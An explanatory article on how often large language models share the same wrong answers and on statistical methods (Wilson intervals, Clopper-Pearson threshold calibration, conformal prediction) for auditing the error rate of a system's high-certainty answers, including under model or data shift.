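A user might ask a second model to check a consistent answer. In the older pair of models that Tan and colleagues compared, only 9.6% of consistent errors overlapped. Zhang and colleagues found far more overlap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the 4,264 items that both models answered, the two shared 159 consistent errors, compared with 45 expected by chance.

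That comparison isn't like for like, because the 45 includes errors of every kind. The matching count is 282, about 6.3 times what chance would produce. For consistent errors alone, the models' overall rates of 5.4% and 5.2% give an expected number of

4,264 × 0.054 × 0.052 ≈ 12

so 159 is about 13 times the chance level. If those rates hold for the shared items, each model made roughly 225 consistent errors on them, and about 70% of these were also consistent errors for the other model.

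Part of the overlap reflects hard questions, which both models are more likely to get wrong. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error. And two models can both be wrong but give different answers, and that disagreement would still alert a user. The study gives no overall count of how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They tested more than 350 models, most of which have since been replaced by newer ones. On one collection of four-option questions, the models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another collection, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate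 models, even when they came from different companies.

Newer models show signs of this too. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of Ding's science questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them (71%). The expected share was 38%, after allowing for each model's bias toward certain option letters. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was six of 12, too few to rule out chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

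*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help.

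This goes too far, because the vote was much better than the average model, which was right only 74.6% of the time. Faulty questions also caused some of the shared errors. A few referred to a document the models hadn't received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the case for asking several models. Liu had one model write 12 answers to each problem and compared ways of picking one, including taking the most common answer and using the answers of four models from different companies, each of which had answered the problem once. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the most common answer was right on 36.7%. The answer picked with the help of the four models was right on 56.7%, the highest score possible because none of the 12 answers to the remaining problems was right. The four models' own majority answer, which didn't have to be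 among the 12, was right on 70%. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0% to 4% of the questions in five mathematics sets, 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

The figure for science may be too low. The four models' majority answer was right on only 37% of those questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, reached 63% on a subset of the same questions in Ding's study. If Liu's software failed to read some of the answers, the models would have appeared to agree less often than they did. Even so, a second opinion from another company's model is clearly worth having in mathematics, where a question has many possible wrong answers.

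### Auditing a system's most certain answers

The error rate among consistent answers was 5.8% in one study and 48% in another, so nobody can look up the right figure for a new system. To estimate it, one has to check some of the system's own answers:

1. Decide what counts as high certainty, including the confidence method, the number of paraphrases and the threshold.
2. Take the questions that people really ask the system and draw a random sample of its high-certainty answers, one per question.
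3. Have people check each answer against a reliable source, without telling them the confidence.
4. Report the share of wrong answers with an interval.

Replacing the people in the third step with another language model is risky. Kim and colleagues used models as judges and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors it shared with them as right.

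Suppose 12 of 200 answers are wrong, so the estimated error rate p is 6%. One common choice for the interval is Wilson's formula, which Manrique and colleagues also used. With n answers and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives an interval of about 3.5% to 10.2%. With 60 wrong answers in 1,000, the estimate is still 6%, but the interval is narrower, from 4.7% to 7.6%.

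A sample without any errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in 300 answers is (1 − r)^300. This equals 5% when r is about 1%, so the upper limit is about 1% with 95% confidence.

The formula assumes that the checked answers are independent. A model that has one fact wrong may get all ten paraphrases of a question wrong, so ten paraphrases of each of 20 questions amount to fewer than 200 independent checks. Kousar and colleagues handled their repeated answers by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's five answers together.

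Checking a sample of high-certainty answers shows roughly how often they are wrong. Estimating their share of all errors also requires checking a sample of the other answers. Suppose a system gives 9,000 high-certainty answers and 1,000 others. If 12 of 200 sampled high-certainty answers (6%) and 30 of 100 sampled others (30%) are wrong, the estimated totals are 540 and 300 errors. High-certainty answers would then make up 540/840, or 64%, of the errors. Uncertainty in the 6% rate alone puts that share anywhere from 51% to 75%.

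Zhang and colleagues recommend running this check on a small labelled sample before anyone relies on consistency in a new field. They also propose that evaluators publish the error rate among accepted answers and the share of all errors that those answers account for.

### Choosing a threshold for a target error rate

Often the user has an acceptable error rate in mind and needs to know how certain an answer must be to meet it. A high AUROC doesn't provide that threshold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score can rank errors well without certifying the error rate of the answers that pass the threshold.

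Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, describe a method that can. It needs a set of questions with known answers, called a calibration set. For each possible threshold, one counts the accepted answers m and the wrong ones among them, w. One then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, using a formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The limit is the rate r at which w or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ, for example 5%:

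Σ C(m, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(m − k) = δ, where the sum runs over k from 0 to w

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of m. The method picks the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is no higher than the target. Here is an invented example for a target of 5%:

| Accept if agreement is at least | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
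| 0.9 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 9 | 3% | 5.2% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 7.2% |

The threshold should be 0.9. At 0.8 the observed error rate is 3%, but with only 300 answers the true rate could be above 5%.

Trying many thresholds raises the chance that one of them passes by luck. One remedy is to fix the order of the thresholds in advance, test the strictest first, and stop at the first failure. This is a simple case of "learn then test", which treats each setting as a hypothesis and corrects for the number of tests.

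Sometimes no threshold on the agreement score meets the target error rate. In the financial study, 5.8% of the consistent answers were wrong, and on multiple-choice questions those answers were already unanimous. Agreement can't go any higher, so no threshold would have met a target of 5%. The user would then need a different kind of evidence, such as a search for sources.

### What conformal methods guarantee

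Conformal prediction solves a different problem, because it gives a list of options instead of a single answer. For each of 99 questions with known answers, we score how poorly the model rated the right answer, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave that answer. We sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. For a new question, the list contains every option that scores no higher than the cutoff. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list contains the right answer.

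This guarantee covers the list, not any single answer on it. A list with both "Canberra" and "Sydney" counts as a success, although a reader can't tell from it which city is the capital. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) makes the same distinction and names COIN among the methods that do control the error rate of accepted answers.

Another option is to make an uncertain answer less specific. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) samples many answers, groups them by meaning and combines as many groups as the target requires. If the sampled answers for the largest US city are Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, the method might produce "a coastal city". But if every sample is the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney", there is only one group and nothing to combine, so the answer stays just as specific.

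Like the guarantee for lists, COIN's guarantee for single answers holds only on average over all questions. Suppose 95% of the accepted answers come from ordinary questions, with an error rate of 1%, and 5% come from questions about popular misconceptions, with an error rate of 60%. The overall error rate is just under 4%, which meets a target of 5%, but most of the answers about misconceptions are wrong. One can detect this problem only by checking enough answers from each group separately. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses it.

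### When to repeat the audit

The guarantees also assume exchangeability, meaning the calibration questions and the new ones could trade places without changing the probabilities. A new model breaks this assumption, and a small change to the old one can too.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the eight small models the same and changed only the temperature and the quantization, which stores a network's numbers with less precision to save memory. With a target of 90%, the lists for MMLU-Pro contained the right option 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9% and the worst case to 50.8%. On other models and question sets, the effect was mild or the lists became longer than necessary, so it is hard to predict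 how much harm a change in settings will do.

The questions can change while the model stays the same. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight classifiers, which weren't language models, on supply-chain data into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases in which the list contained the right label fell by less than 1% for some and by more than 70% for others. Standard statistical tests detected a change in the data for all eight, but did little to indicate which would fail. Detecting a change is therefore a reason to draw a new sample and check the answers again, because only the new labels can show how much the error rate has changed.
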